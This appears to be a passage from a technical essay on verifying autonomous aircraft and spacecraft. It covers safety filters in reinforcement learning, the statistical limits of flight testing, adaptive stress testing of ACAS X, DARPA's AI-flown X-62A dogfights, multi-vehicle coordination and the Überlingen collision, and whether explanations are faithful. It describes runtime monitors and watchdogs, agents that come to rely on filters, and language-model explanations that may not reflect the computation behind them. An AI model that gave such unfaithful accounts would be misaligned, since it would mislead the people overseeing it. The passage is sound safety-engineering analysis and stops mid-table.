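Other researchers consider reliance on the filter acceptable or even useful. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) accept that an agent may perform badly without its filter, but argue that this doesn't matter if the filter stays on in use. In their tests on a small drone, an agent trained without a filter followed its path poorly once they added one, because it kept pushing against the limits. An agent trained with the filter flew more smoothly.

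*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) supports this view with a theorem about a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action and never changes a safe one. An agent that learns the best policy with such a filter, and then operates with the same filter, does as well in the long run as the best agent that respects the limits without a filter. But real filters are rarely perfect in this sense. Guardrails, for instance, begins to change commands well before it has to.

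Several papers build on the same idea. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the agent's reward and relies on the filter to keep the agent safe. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains agents to choose actions that avoid unnecessary corrections, and describes using the same filter in training and operation as critical. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that agents needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps with a filter than without one, because the filter let them wait longer between commands.

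The agent's dependence on the filter therefore matters only if the filter may sometimes be unavailable. Suppose an agent would break a limit on one flight in 100 and the filter fails on one in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the vehicle breaks a limit on one flight in 100,000. If the agent has instead learned to leave safety to the filter and would break a limit on nearly every flight without it, the vehicle breaks one on about one flight in 1,000, even though the filter is as reliable as before.

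The failures may not be independent either. A filter built like Auto GCAS switches itself off when a sensor it needs fails, which would leave an agent that relies on it flying without the filter and with a faulty sensor. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. Following that advice means testing the agent with the filter off, at least in simulation, and recording how often the filter intervenes in flight. If the filter has to correct the vehicle every few seconds, the agent keeps choosing badly, but the flight path alone would not reveal this because the vehicle never breaks a limit.

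## What testing can and cannot show

A flight test exercises the whole vehicle, including the parts that a proof leaves out, and can reveal faults that nobody thought to model. But each flight is only one sequence of events. Engineers need many flights to judge how likely the next one is to succeed, and for the strictest requirements they need far more than anyone could fly.

### Counting hours without a failure

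Suppose a drone fails at random, at an average rate of λ failures an hour. The probability that it flies for n hours without failing is exp(−λn). If λ is 3/n, this probability is exp(−3), or about 5%. Engineers who have seen n hours without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have caused at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. The hours needed grow in step with the requirement:

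| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Remote Agent, the planner that stopped on Deep Space 1, shows how little a few hundred hours of testing can establish. Even if its 300 hours of ground testing had passed without any failures, they would have ruled out only rates above one failure per 100 hours. At that rate, a system has about a one-in-five chance of failing on any given day.

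Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the general case in 1993. They put the usual requirement for software that lives depend on at a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion, for missions of one to ten hours. Software doesn't wear out, so a program's output for a given input and internal state is either right or wrong. Its failures look random because its inputs arrive unpredictably. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and the program receives K inputs an hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is

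1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − exp(−Kpt)

A flight control program that receives ten inputs a second and may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion must have a probability of failure per input, p, below about 3 in 10¹⁵. Measuring p by testing also requires test inputs that resemble those in service, someone who can recognise every wrong output, and a p that stays constant. Butler and Finelli note that if p changed during the mission, even more testing would be needed.

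Testing can still take too long when engineers repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program's probability of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the 23rd alone would take an average of 340,000 years to appear.

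Separate teams can also write three versions of a program, and the system can use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two of the three fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Proving by experiment that versions fail independently at such low rates would take as long as testing the whole system.

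Cheap computing has weakened one part of the 1993 argument. Butler and Finelli assumed that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of a system to be tested at once. A thousand computers that each simulate flights a thousand times faster than real time would cover 3 billion hours in about four months. However, this would only put a limit on the failure rate in the simulator, and the vehicle's rate could be higher.

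Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that science can justify only relatively modest claims. Such claims are still useful when a failure would do little harm. A hundred survey drones over empty desert could show a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours by flying 300 hours each. But if engineers change the software halfway through, they can count the earlier hours only if they can show that the change doesn't affect the result.

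### Whether probability is the right measure

Safety standards usually rate a hazard by its severity and probability. AIAA accepts the severity rating for autonomous systems but doubts that probability suits complex software. Engineers can measure how long a physical part lasts on average before it breaks. A trained network usually isn't random in that way, but a slightly different state may produce a drastically different response. AIAA thinks engineers probably need a substitute measure, perhaps a different one for each kind of software.

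Butler and Finelli's model resolves part of this objection, because a deterministic program still fails at random if its inputs vary at random. The 3/n rule also remains valid despite abrupt changes in the response, provided the tests sample each kind of situation as often as it occurs in service.

It is harder to know how often each situation occurs. The invented two-neuron network described earlier fails to alert the pilot when another aircraft is between about 2.33 and 2.5 kilometres away. If the distances to other aircraft are spread evenly between 0 and 2.5 kilometres, it fails in 7% of cases. If the aircraft moves to a region where most distances are near 2.4 kilometres, the same software fails in most cases. A failure probability therefore describes a program in a particular environment, and people often send autonomous vehicles into environments that nobody has measured.

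### Searching for likely failures

Random simulation of a safe system spends nearly all its time on flights in which nothing goes wrong. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) instead used reinforcement learning to look for failures in prototypes of ACAS X. The learning agent tries to make the system fail by controlling the disturbances around it, which in these tests were the manoeuvres that pilots made when they weren't following the system's advice.

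The agent's reward has three parts:

- It earns a fixed reward if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision, which has the same distance limits as a collision in the ACAS X proof.
- If the encounter ends without one, it loses points according to how far apart the aircraft were at their closest.
- At each step it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.

With the penalty for distance, the agent can tell whether it is getting closer to a collision before it has found one. The logarithms steer it towards likely collisions, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose the agent can cause a collision with three manoeuvres that each have a probability of 0.1, or with one that has a probability of 0.0001. The three score −6.9 in total and the one scores −9.2, so the agent chooses the three. Without the logarithms, it could choose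 collisions that no system could prevent, such as one in which a pilot swerves into another aircraft at the last moment.

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a finished program whose internal state the researchers couldn't see. They therefore let the agent choose the seeds, the numbers that set the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising moment and try different continuations, and engineers could replay any failure it found.

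The search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters, with the same computing time, found none. The search's figures aren't failure rates, because the agent was trying to cause collisions.

Several near collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond. An aircraft instructed to climb while it was above the other one would start its climb from below, towards the other aircraft. In some encounters with three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages about which should climb and which should descend. The system then instructed them all to fly at the same vertical rate, so they came closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on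 it.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the agent for making one fail while the other succeeded. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 encounters in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. In some of the 28, ACAS X had waited longer before alerting. Waiting reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The search therefore found some of the collisions that the designers had accepted, knowingly or not, by penalizing alerts.

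Random simulation is better than adaptive stress testing for measuring how often such failures happen. In one set of 75 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS and 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X. Adaptive stress testing finds examples of failures that engineers can study, but if it finds none, they can't tell whether there are no failures or the search missed them.

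Both methods depend on the simulator. In the stress tests, the sensors had no noise and every pilot eventually followed the advice, so the search could not have found a collision like the one at Überlingen, where a crew followed the air traffic controller instead.

### From simulation to orbit

A simulator leaves out whatever its makers didn't know or didn't think important. DART's simulated GPS receiver measured velocity perfectly, so more simulated approaches would not have exposed the fault that made the real spacecraft collide. Adding detail helps but slows the simulator, which is a problem when a learning agent may need millions of practice runs.

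Hobbs and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on testing spacecraft autonomy, recommend replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages:

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Only the decision software | Bad decisions, across thousands of cases |
| Detailed simulation | Only the decision software | Unexpected interactions between parts, such as an actuator reaching its limit |
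| Processor in the loop | The flight computer | Timing faults and mistakes in exchanging data |
| Hardware in the loop | The computer, control electronics, and actuators or sensors | Differences between real and simulated equipment |
| Robotic emulation | A physical model that moves like the spacecraft | Trouble with cameras, noise or physical contact |
| Flight | The whole vehicle | Whatever the earlier stages left out |

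"In the loop" means that the software's commands affect what it senses next. Traditional tests often feed software recorded data instead. If a satellite's software responds to a recording by commanding a wrong turn, the next recorded reading doesn't reflect that turn, so the test can't show where the mistake would lead.

Hobbs and colleagues used these stages for the small satellite whose network had to point a sensor while avoiding the Sun. They ran thousands of simple simulations, including adaptive stress tests, and some that were more detailed. They then ran ten tests with the flight processor and eight with a copy of the satellite's control board. They skipped robotic emulation because the network didn't have to interpret sensor data such as images.

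The processor tests showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, and that the software was calculating the pointing commands incorrectly. The team fixed both problems before the flight. Eight successful tests would be compatible with a failure rate of 31%, so these later stages can't establish reliability, but they can expose a particular kind of mistake in a few runs.

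In orbit, the satellite's orientation usually stayed within 5 degrees of the simulations, with the largest differences while it settled after big turns. The researchers had to run these simulations after the flight because they couldn't have known the satellite's exact starting state days in advance. The match is therefore good evidence that the simulator modelled the satellite's motion accurately, but weaker evidence that ground tests can predict a particular flight. The hardware tests didn't include broken sensors or actuators, so the match isn't evidence of how the network would handle them.

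Because tests can't cover every situation, the researchers also developed a watchdog, a program that estimates how well the network is about to perform. It uses a statistical model, fitted to simulated flights, that relates activity inside the network to whether the satellite met its requirements. The model also calculates how unusual the current situation is compared with those simulations. When the watchdog was applied to data from the flight, the performance it predicted began to fall after about 900 seconds, some 350 seconds before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one event. The situation also resembled the simulations, so the flight didn't test whether the watchdog would detect an unfamiliar one. The satellite was turning to avoid the Sun, so taking control in response to the warning might have made matters worse.

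Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap", in which people won't trust an autonomous system without more testing and won't allow more testing of a system they don't trust. One way to address this problem is to test the system in an aircraft with a human pilot on board.

### Learned agents in a real fighter

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which had held the AlphaDogfight Trials, moved its agents from simulated F-16s to a real aircraft, the X-62A, in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes several flights over a few days. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, its own agents also flew the aircraft that month, and the two programmes made 12 flights in total. The opponents were computer-generated, but the agents had to stay within the boundaries of real airspace.

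In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finally flew nose to nose with their opponent. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second.

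The AI agents learned to dogfight in billions of simulated runs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so training did not discourage turns that would have damaged a real F-16. The developers added such a rule before the live flights.

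Other rules covered conduct as well as safety. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes a Defense Department statement that the team trained and tested agents to stay within the aircraft's flight limits and avoid hitting the ground or other aircraft. The agents also had to follow combat training rules, respect weapons engagement zones and fire only along a clear path. The department says the team developed these methods "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy", so the evidence for compliance came from training and testing rather than formal proof.

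Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent, and the aircraft had automatic safety trips that cut off an experimental controller if it exceeded set limits. An AFRL official said the design of the trips was key to testing quickly, because engineers could change an agent after one flight and fly it again within hours without raising airworthiness problems. Kohler writes that the pilots never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights. That is reassuring, but outsiders can't tell from it how often the automatic trips acted or how close the agents came to a limit.

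DARPA also says that the agents never broke the training rules, but with so few flights, that record doesn't support the conclusion in Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* that they flew as safely as a human pilot. Even if one unchanged agent had flown 21 times without a violation, it might still break a rule on up to 13% of flights, at 95% confidence.

The agents also changed during testing. Kohler reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Revising software this quickly is a good way to find and correct mistakes, but engineers then cannot pool the flights as evidence about the final version.

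Sources disagree on whether the 21 flights include the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing a briefing by officials, reports that 21 missions came before the dogfights. DefenseScoop and Defense One (2024) count 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, when the dogfights took place, so the total probably includes them.

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, declined to reveal who won because the result was classified. He told Defense One that the purpose was to show a way of testing such agents safely. In December 2023, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall had said after a DARPA briefing that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he didn't make clear whether he meant simulated or real fights. Knowing who won would help less in judging conformance than knowing the details of the rules, because an agent could win by breaking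 a rule or lose while following all of them.

Real combat would also be harder than these tests. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A doesn't use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. Even if an agent obeyed the rule about clear paths of fire when it knew where every aircraft was, it might break the rule after losing track of one. DARPA plans to study fights among several agents with incomplete and uncertain information in a follow-on project, AI Reinforcements. The Air Force also expects to use the lessons in VENOM, another programme for testing autonomy on F-16s.

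Kendall has said the results contributed to his decision to go ahead with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a programme of uncrewed aircraft that would fight alongside piloted ones. These aircraft have no safety pilot, so automatic limits and remote operators must do that job. The dogfights provide little evidence on whether an uncrewed aircraft could recover from an agent's mistake, because the pilots never had to intervene. To test that, engineers would have to provoke rule violations, as the pilot did in the Guardrails flights, and record every intervention as well as every violation.

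## Objectives shared by several vehicles and people

The US Air Force wants to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside piloted ones. Each uncrewed aircraft will have its own orders, and each formation will have an objective that its members share. Showing that every aircraft follows its own orders is not enough to show that the formation will meet the shared objective, as an example with two survey drones illustrates.

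Each drone has time to photograph one site before it must return. The table shows how many points the pictures are worth, which depends on the drone's camera. If both drones photograph the same site, only the better pictures count.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Drone 2 | 8 | 2 |

If each drone's individual objective is to take the most valuable pictures it can, both fly to A. Each drone conforms perfectly to its objective, but the team gets only 10 points. It could have had 17 if drone 1 had flown to B and drone 2 to A.

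Engineers could change the individual objectives so that each drone counts only what it adds to the team's total. If drone 2 is going to A, drone 1 would add 2 points there and 9 at B, so it goes to B and the team gets 17. But if drone 1 is already going to A, drone 2 adds nothing there and 2 points at B, so it goes to B and the team gets 12. Neither drone can then raise the total by changing only its own plan, because the total would fall to 9 if drone 1 moved to B and to 10 if drone 2 moved to A. To reach 17, they have to swap sites together, which requires some form of agreement.

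### Dividing the work by auction

One way to reach agreement is an auction. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, describe two versions that need no auctioneer. In the simpler one, each vehicle takes a single task:

1. A vehicle without a task looks for tasks that it values more than the highest bid it has heard, and bids on the one it values most.
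2. The vehicles tell their neighbours the highest bid they know of for each task and who made it.
3. A vehicle that has been outbid gives up the task and bids again.

Drone 1 bids 10 for site A and drone 2 bids 8. After they exchange bids, drone 2 gives up A and bids 2 for B. Drone 1 already has a task, so it doesn't bid for B, and the team gets 12 points. The auction prevents the duplicate visit but misses the best assignment because it is greedy, meaning it awards the highest bid first and never changes that award.

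The auction always gets at least half of the best possible score. Each award rules out at most two pairings that the best assignment might have used, one because the drone is now busy and one because the site is taken. Giving A to drone 1 rules out drone 1 at B, worth 9, and drone 2 at A, worth 8. Neither can be worth more than the 10 points of the award, or the auction would have chosen it first, so together they are worth at most twice the award. In this example, the auction gets 71% of the best score. If A and B were worth 10 and 9.9 points to drone 1, and 9.9 and 0 to drone 2, it would get 10 of a possible 19.8 points, barely more than half.

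In the more general version, each vehicle builds a list of tasks, repeatedly adding the one that raises the list's value most. If it loses a task to a higher bidder, it also gives up everything it added afterwards, because it had valued those tasks on the assumption that it would do the lost one too. Choi and colleagues prove that both versions settle on an assignment without conflicts, and that the result has a guaranteed minimum quality, which is again half the best possible score. The guarantee has conditions:

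- **Diminishing returns.** A task must never become more valuable to a vehicle because the vehicle has taken on another one.
- **A connected network.** Bids must reach every vehicle, if necessary by way of others. Two drones that can't exchange bids may both fly to A.
- **Accurate values.** The guarantee is about the values that the vehicles calculate, which may be wrong.

The condition about returns fails when tasks complement each other. Suppose drone 1 earns 20 points for photographing both sides of a cliff, because it can then build a three-dimensional model, but only 1 point for photographing one side. Drone 2 can't build the model and earns 2 points for each side. A greedy auction compares bids of 1 and 2 for the first side, awards it to drone 2, and then does the same for the second side. The team earns 4 points when it could have earned 20.

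Choi and colleagues show that the vehicles still agree on an assignment without conflicts when they have different information about the situation. But part of that assignment can be useless, because a drone that underestimates the wind can win a site it cannot reach.

A central computer would find the 17-point assignment at once, and efficient methods exist for much larger teams when each vehicle takes one task. An auction is more useful when no single computer can reach every vehicle, or when each vehicle takes several tasks whose values depend on one another, which makes the best assignment much harder to find. Guillet, Grand and colleagues extended the auction method in 2025 so that one agent can bid on behalf of another. This allows anything from fully decentralised to fully human-controlled allocation, so an operator who noticed the better assignment could bid to send drone 1 to B.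 The researchers have tested the extension only in simulation so far.

### Four elements of collaboration

Bidding settles who does what, but a team needs more than that. AIAA lists at least four elements of successful collaboration, which it adapted from NASA's taxonomy:

- *Joint knowledge and understanding* means that members collect, share and interpret information in order to plan together. In the auction, this is the exchange of bids.
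- *Behaviour and intent prediction* means forecasting what other members will do. NASA's examples include the alerts that help one aircraft detect and avoid another, which depend on how people are likely to respond.
- *Goal and task negotiation* means agreeing on present and future activities, their priorities and who will carry them out. An airline's operations centre does this every day.
- *Operational trust building* means assuring every member that the system is operating as they expect. NASA gives the example of the cockpit display that shows which mode the autopilot is in.

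These elements depend on one another. For example, exchanging messages doesn't produce joint knowledge if members interpret the messages differently. Sifakis distinguishes technical integration, which gives a robot the channels and formats to exchange messages, from cognitive integration, which lets it understand what the messages mean and what other robots intend. If drone 1 bid in points and drone 2 in minutes of flying time, the auction couldn't meaningfully compare their bids, even if every message arrived intact.

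### The Überlingen collision

The collision over Überlingen on the night of 1 July 2002 involved two crews, two TCAS units and a controller, and most of them followed their own rules. A Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were both at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders, TCAS data and radar.

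The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, at 21:34:56 UTC, TCAS advised the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. The Boeing's crew switched off the autopilot about two seconds later and began descending. On the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the advisories.

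TCAS's advice would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. The controller's instruction would probably have separated them too if neither crew had followed TCAS, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, about 1,100 feet above the height of the collision. Instead, one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

Neither the controller nor TCAS had information about the other's instructions. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent to Zurich 23 seconds after the advisory, only 13 seconds before the collision. TCAS's advice to the Boeing was also based on a false prediction that the Tupolev would climb, and the controller's instruction to the Tupolev was based on a false prediction that the Boeing would stay level.

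There was no time to negotiate in 36 seconds, so people had to settle in advance which instruction took priority. But BFU found that the rules published by international and national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete, not standardised and in places contradictory. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as saying that TCAS is designed for only one response to an advisory, which is to follow it. The Tupolev's crew did not follow its advisory, which BFU lists among the immediate causes, along with the controller's late reaction. The manuals crews use need to state this rule plainly, because designing the system around it is not enough.

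BFU also found that the Swiss air traffic company had for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested. The shared objective of keeping aircraft apart therefore depended on managers as well as on the people and machines involved in the last minute.

The International Civil Aviation Organization has since explicitly required pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. A controller who learns of an advisory must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over. This removes the contradiction, but the controller must still learn of the advisory in time. At Überlingen, the controller would have had 13 seconds after the crew's report to act on the new rule.

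### Combining proofs about separate agents

Engineers could look for such contradictions by analyzing the whole team at once, but the number of cases grows quickly. If two agents can each be in 1,000 states, together they can be in up to a million. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids most of this growth. Engineers prove what each agent will do, assuming the others behave as specified, and then combine these proofs into one about the team.

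Dennis and colleagues illustrate the method with two robots at a collapsed building. One searches for a survivor, and the other lifts the rubble. In slightly simplified form, with "found" standing for the searcher's belief that it has found someone and "free" for the lifter's belief that the person is free, the argument is:

searcher: G(found → F sent)

radio: G(sent → F received)

lifter: G(received → F free)

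therefore: G(found → F free)

The researchers checked the searcher's and lifter's programs separately, giving each one every possible combination of the relevant observations and messages. The line about the radio is an assumption that someone else has to justify. The conclusion follows from chaining the three lines together, which a logic program can confirm automatically.

They also extended their work on a single satellite to a leader that assigns four satellites their places in a line. They proved that the leader eventually believes the formation is complete, assuming that every satellite it instructs eventually reports being in position. They proved that a satellite eventually sends that report if its route planning and flying work, and that it sends the report only if it believes it is in position. Checking the leader needed 1,381 states and took 18 minutes, while checking that a satellite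 sends its report needed 472 states and took less than four minutes. When the leader had to change the formation from a square to a line, checking it needed 3,333 states and took over an hour.

The proof about the team covers less than the proof about its members. Dennis and colleagues checked a single satellite with broken thrusters but left thruster failures out of the team analysis to save time. They also excluded corrupted messages and unknown agents, and state that the results do not apply if a malicious agent sends conflicting messages.

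The same method exposes the contradiction at Überlingen. TCAS keeps two aircraft apart on the assumption that both crews follow its advice, and the controller assumes that both follow his instructions. If TCAS and the controller give one crew opposite instructions, that crew cannot satisfy both assumptions. Anyone who had written the two assumptions side by side could have seen this without modelling the aircraft.

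### When the assumptions are circular

The robots' argument isn't circular, because the searcher acts without waiting for the lifter. Suppose that two drones must both leave a landing pad, and each promises to leave eventually once the other has left. Engineers can prove both promises, but this doesn't prove that either drone will leave, because both can keep their promises by staying on the pad forever. The same kind of deadlock stopped Remote Agent, when two tasks each waited for the other's signal.

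Circular reasoning is sound for some promises that something will never happen. Suppose a line divides an area shared by two drones. Engineers prove that if drone 2 has stayed on its side up to now, drone 1 will stay on its side for the next step, and they prove the same with the drones reversed. If both drones start on their own sides, they stay there for the first step, therefore also for the second, and so on indefinitely. Each promise depends only on what the other drone has already done, so neither drone has to wait for the other.

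The difference matters in practice because proving that vehicles stay apart requires a different argument from proving that they complete their task. Designers may have a valid proof that the vehicles in a team never collide, but no valid proof that any of them will ever move.

### Lost messages

No real radio satisfies the assumption that every message eventually arrives. Repeating messages helps. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, all five of five attempts fail only once in 100,000 times. But if a hill stands between two drones, the attempts are not independent and all five fail together. "Eventually" is also too weak for many purposes, since a message that takes two days to reach the lifter satisfies the formula but may come too late to save the survivor.

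Some kinds of agreement are impossible over an unreliable link. The two survey drones could raise their score from 12 to 17 by swapping sites, but only if both move. If drone 1 goes to B and drone 2 stays there, the score falls to 9. Drone 1 could propose the swap and wait for a confirmation, but drone 2 wouldn't know whether its confirmation had arrived, so it would need a reply, and so on.

No number of replies solves this. Suppose some exchange of messages guaranteed that both drones would swap or neither would. Its last message might get lost, so each drone must make the same choice whether or not it arrives, and the exchange would work without it. The same argument then removes each earlier message in turn, so the drones would have to coordinate without exchanging any messages.

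Engineers therefore have to decide what each vehicle does when it receives no message. The drones could keep their last agreed sites unless they have good evidence that the swap has gone through, which leaves a small chance of getting only 9 points. That risk is reasonable for photographs, but if a mismatch could cause a collision, the vehicles need an arrangement that stays safe when only one of them moves, such as separate heights.

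### Emergent behaviour

Sifakis warns that a large system can deadlock, or keep its agents busy without progress, even if engineers have shown each agent to be safe. Agents that are harmless individually can also produce dangerous behaviour together. Two delivery robots that give way to each other at a narrow door will deadlock, because both wait. If both instead step aside, always in the same direction, they can block each other repeatedly.

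Assume-guarantee reasoning can still reveal this problem, because a correct attempt at a combined proof that both robots get through the door would have failed. But engineers have to check the team's behaviour explicitly, since separate safety proofs for each member don't show how the team behaves. They also have to identify every way in which members affect one another. Suppose 40 drones share a radio channel that carries one message at a time, and each transmits for 3% of the time. Together they need 120% of the channel, so some messages must fail. Every drone behaves correctly, but the assumption that messages arrive, which holds for a team of ten, is false for this larger team.

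A group's membership can also change, and a proof about a leader and four satellites does not cover a fifth satellite. In the stress tests of ACAS X, encounters among three aircraft produced conflicting messages of a kind that cannot occur between two. Sifakis wants designers to identify and prevent dangerous interactions before building the system. He considers a single central controller impractical for large teams because it becomes a bottleneck and a single point of failure. But he finds that removing all central control makes behaviour harder to predict, and he expects the best designs to have some hierarchy.

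### Starling and Starlink

NASA has tried shared decisions in orbit with Starling, four briefcase-sized satellites launched in July 2023. In one experiment, the satellites measured the density of charged particles in the upper atmosphere from its effect on GPS signals. They shared their observations over radio links and decided among themselves which signals to follow, without waiting for instructions from Earth. The experiment therefore involved both joint knowledge and the negotiation of tasks. A bad choice would have lost some data but could not have caused a collision, so the experiment is evidence that satellites can coordinate in space, but only weak evidence of how safely they would do so when their choices affect one another's paths.

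Avoiding other operators' satellites is harder. Under a 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX, SpaceX's Starlink satellites move out of the way if they might come too close to a NASA spacecraft, which normally stays on its course. This is a simple assume-guarantee arrangement. The Starlink satellite's manoeuvre is safe assuming the NASA spacecraft doesn't also move, and the fixed roles prevent both from dodging in the same direction.

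That assumption becomes restrictive when the NASA satellites also plan their own manoeuvres. After Starling's main mission ended in May 2024, NASA extended it to test coordination with Starlink. The two operators' systems exchange planned trajectories through an automated service on the ground, so each can account for the other's plans before a satellite moves. A promise to announce manoeuvres replaces a fixed promise not to make them. This gives both operators more freedom but makes safety depend on timely and accurate messages. Safety also depends on participation, because a satellite whose operator doesn't use the service remains as unpredictable as before.

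### Three rovers for the Moon

CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration) would give a team of rovers more freedom. JPL built its three rovers, each about the size of a carry-on suitcase, to explore part of the Moon together. According to *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026), their only instruction is to work out among themselves how to explore a patch of ground.

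The rovers are designed to elect a leader, which divides the work, and each rover then plans its own part. Some of the work requires all three to drive in formation, because each rover's ground-penetrating radar can pick up reflections of the others' signals. A rover that left the formation to take a better route for itself could spoil the measurement for all three.

The lunar day is so hot that the rovers must shut down together about every half hour to cool and recharge. When they restart, they exchange reports on their condition and can elect a different leader, so the team can keep working if it loses its leader, unlike a team with a permanent one. But a good plan depends on accurate reports, and an election needs working radio links. If a boulder blocked one rover's radio signal, the design would have to prevent that rover from acting as though it led the whole team.

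CADRE has no results from the Moon yet, so the evidence for its rovers' teamwork comes from simulations and tests on Earth. NASA assigned the rovers to the Intuitive Machines lander that will also carry the Lunar Vertex investigation. In May 2026, NASA aimed to launch that lander before the end of the year, and in early September Kanjumba still described the rovers' journey as a planned one.

### What people need to know

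People are also part of these systems, even when no one is on board. AIAA divides what people need to know about an agent into three levels: what it is doing, why it acted as it did, and what it will do next or would do in other circumstances. The agent may also need information about the state of its human teammates. For example, Autoland checks whether the pilot responds.

Emergency Autoland's radio messages cover part of each level. Controllers hear that the aircraft is landing by itself, what the reason is and which airport it is heading for. The controllers near Denver could clear the runway because they knew what the King Air would do next, even though the reason given was wrong. Boeing had left MCAS out of the 737 MAX pilots' manuals before the Lion Air crash, so the crew had no description of the function that kept lowering the nose. They could feel its effects but could not work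 out why it was acting or predict that it would start again after each correction.

At Überlingen, TCAS gave the Tupolev's crew an instruction but did not indicate that it had instructed the Boeing's crew to descend. The controller, whose instruction was dangerous, had at least mentioned other traffic. An advisory that included the other crew's instruction might have made the danger of descending obvious, but it would have taken longer to hear and understand, and the crew had very little time. When time is this short, people need to learn the reasons and the likely next steps in training, so that a one-word command is enough in flight. A team planning the next day's drive on Mars has time to read an explanation and challenge it.

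Engineers cannot model-check a crew, so the human side of an assume-guarantee argument depends on training, clear rules and observation. TCAS's designers assumed that pilots start to respond within five seconds. The Boeing's crew took about two seconds, and the Tupolev's crew never complied. An engineer who makes this assumption has to find out how often it holds, including when someone else gives the crew conflicting instructions.

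### Whether an explanation gives the real reason

Dennis and colleagues want agents to have explicit reasons that they can report, partly so that users can convince themselves over time that the system reasons competently. This works only if the reported reason is the one that produced the action, and the two can differ in more than one way.

The King Air's message about "pilot incapacitation" was faithful to the software because it reported the conclusion the software was acting on, but the pilots were not incapacitated. An explanation can also be true about the world but unfaithful to the software. Suppose a drone with a low battery turns back and reports the battery as the reason, but a fault in its route planner would have made it turn back anyway. Anyone who checks only the battery will accept the explanation and miss the fault.

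In a belief-desire-intention agent, a record of the rule that fired and the beliefs that triggered it can serve as the explanation. This record is strong evidence if the program makes it from the same data it used to choose the action. With a policy such as ACAS X's, the complete reason for an alert is that it had the lowest expected cost. No pilot could use that reason in the time available, so any helpful explanation has to simplify it. A neural network provides no record of rules and beliefs, so engineers have to add a separate program to explain its actions. A language model can write its own explanation of a route, but the explanation may not describe the computation that produced the route, even if it is fluent.

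Engineers can test an explanation by treating it as a prediction. If the drone turned back because of its battery, then in a simulator it should continue when everything is the same except that the battery is full. One replay may not be enough, however, because an action can have more than one sufficient reason:

| Battery | Wind | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Strong | Turn back |
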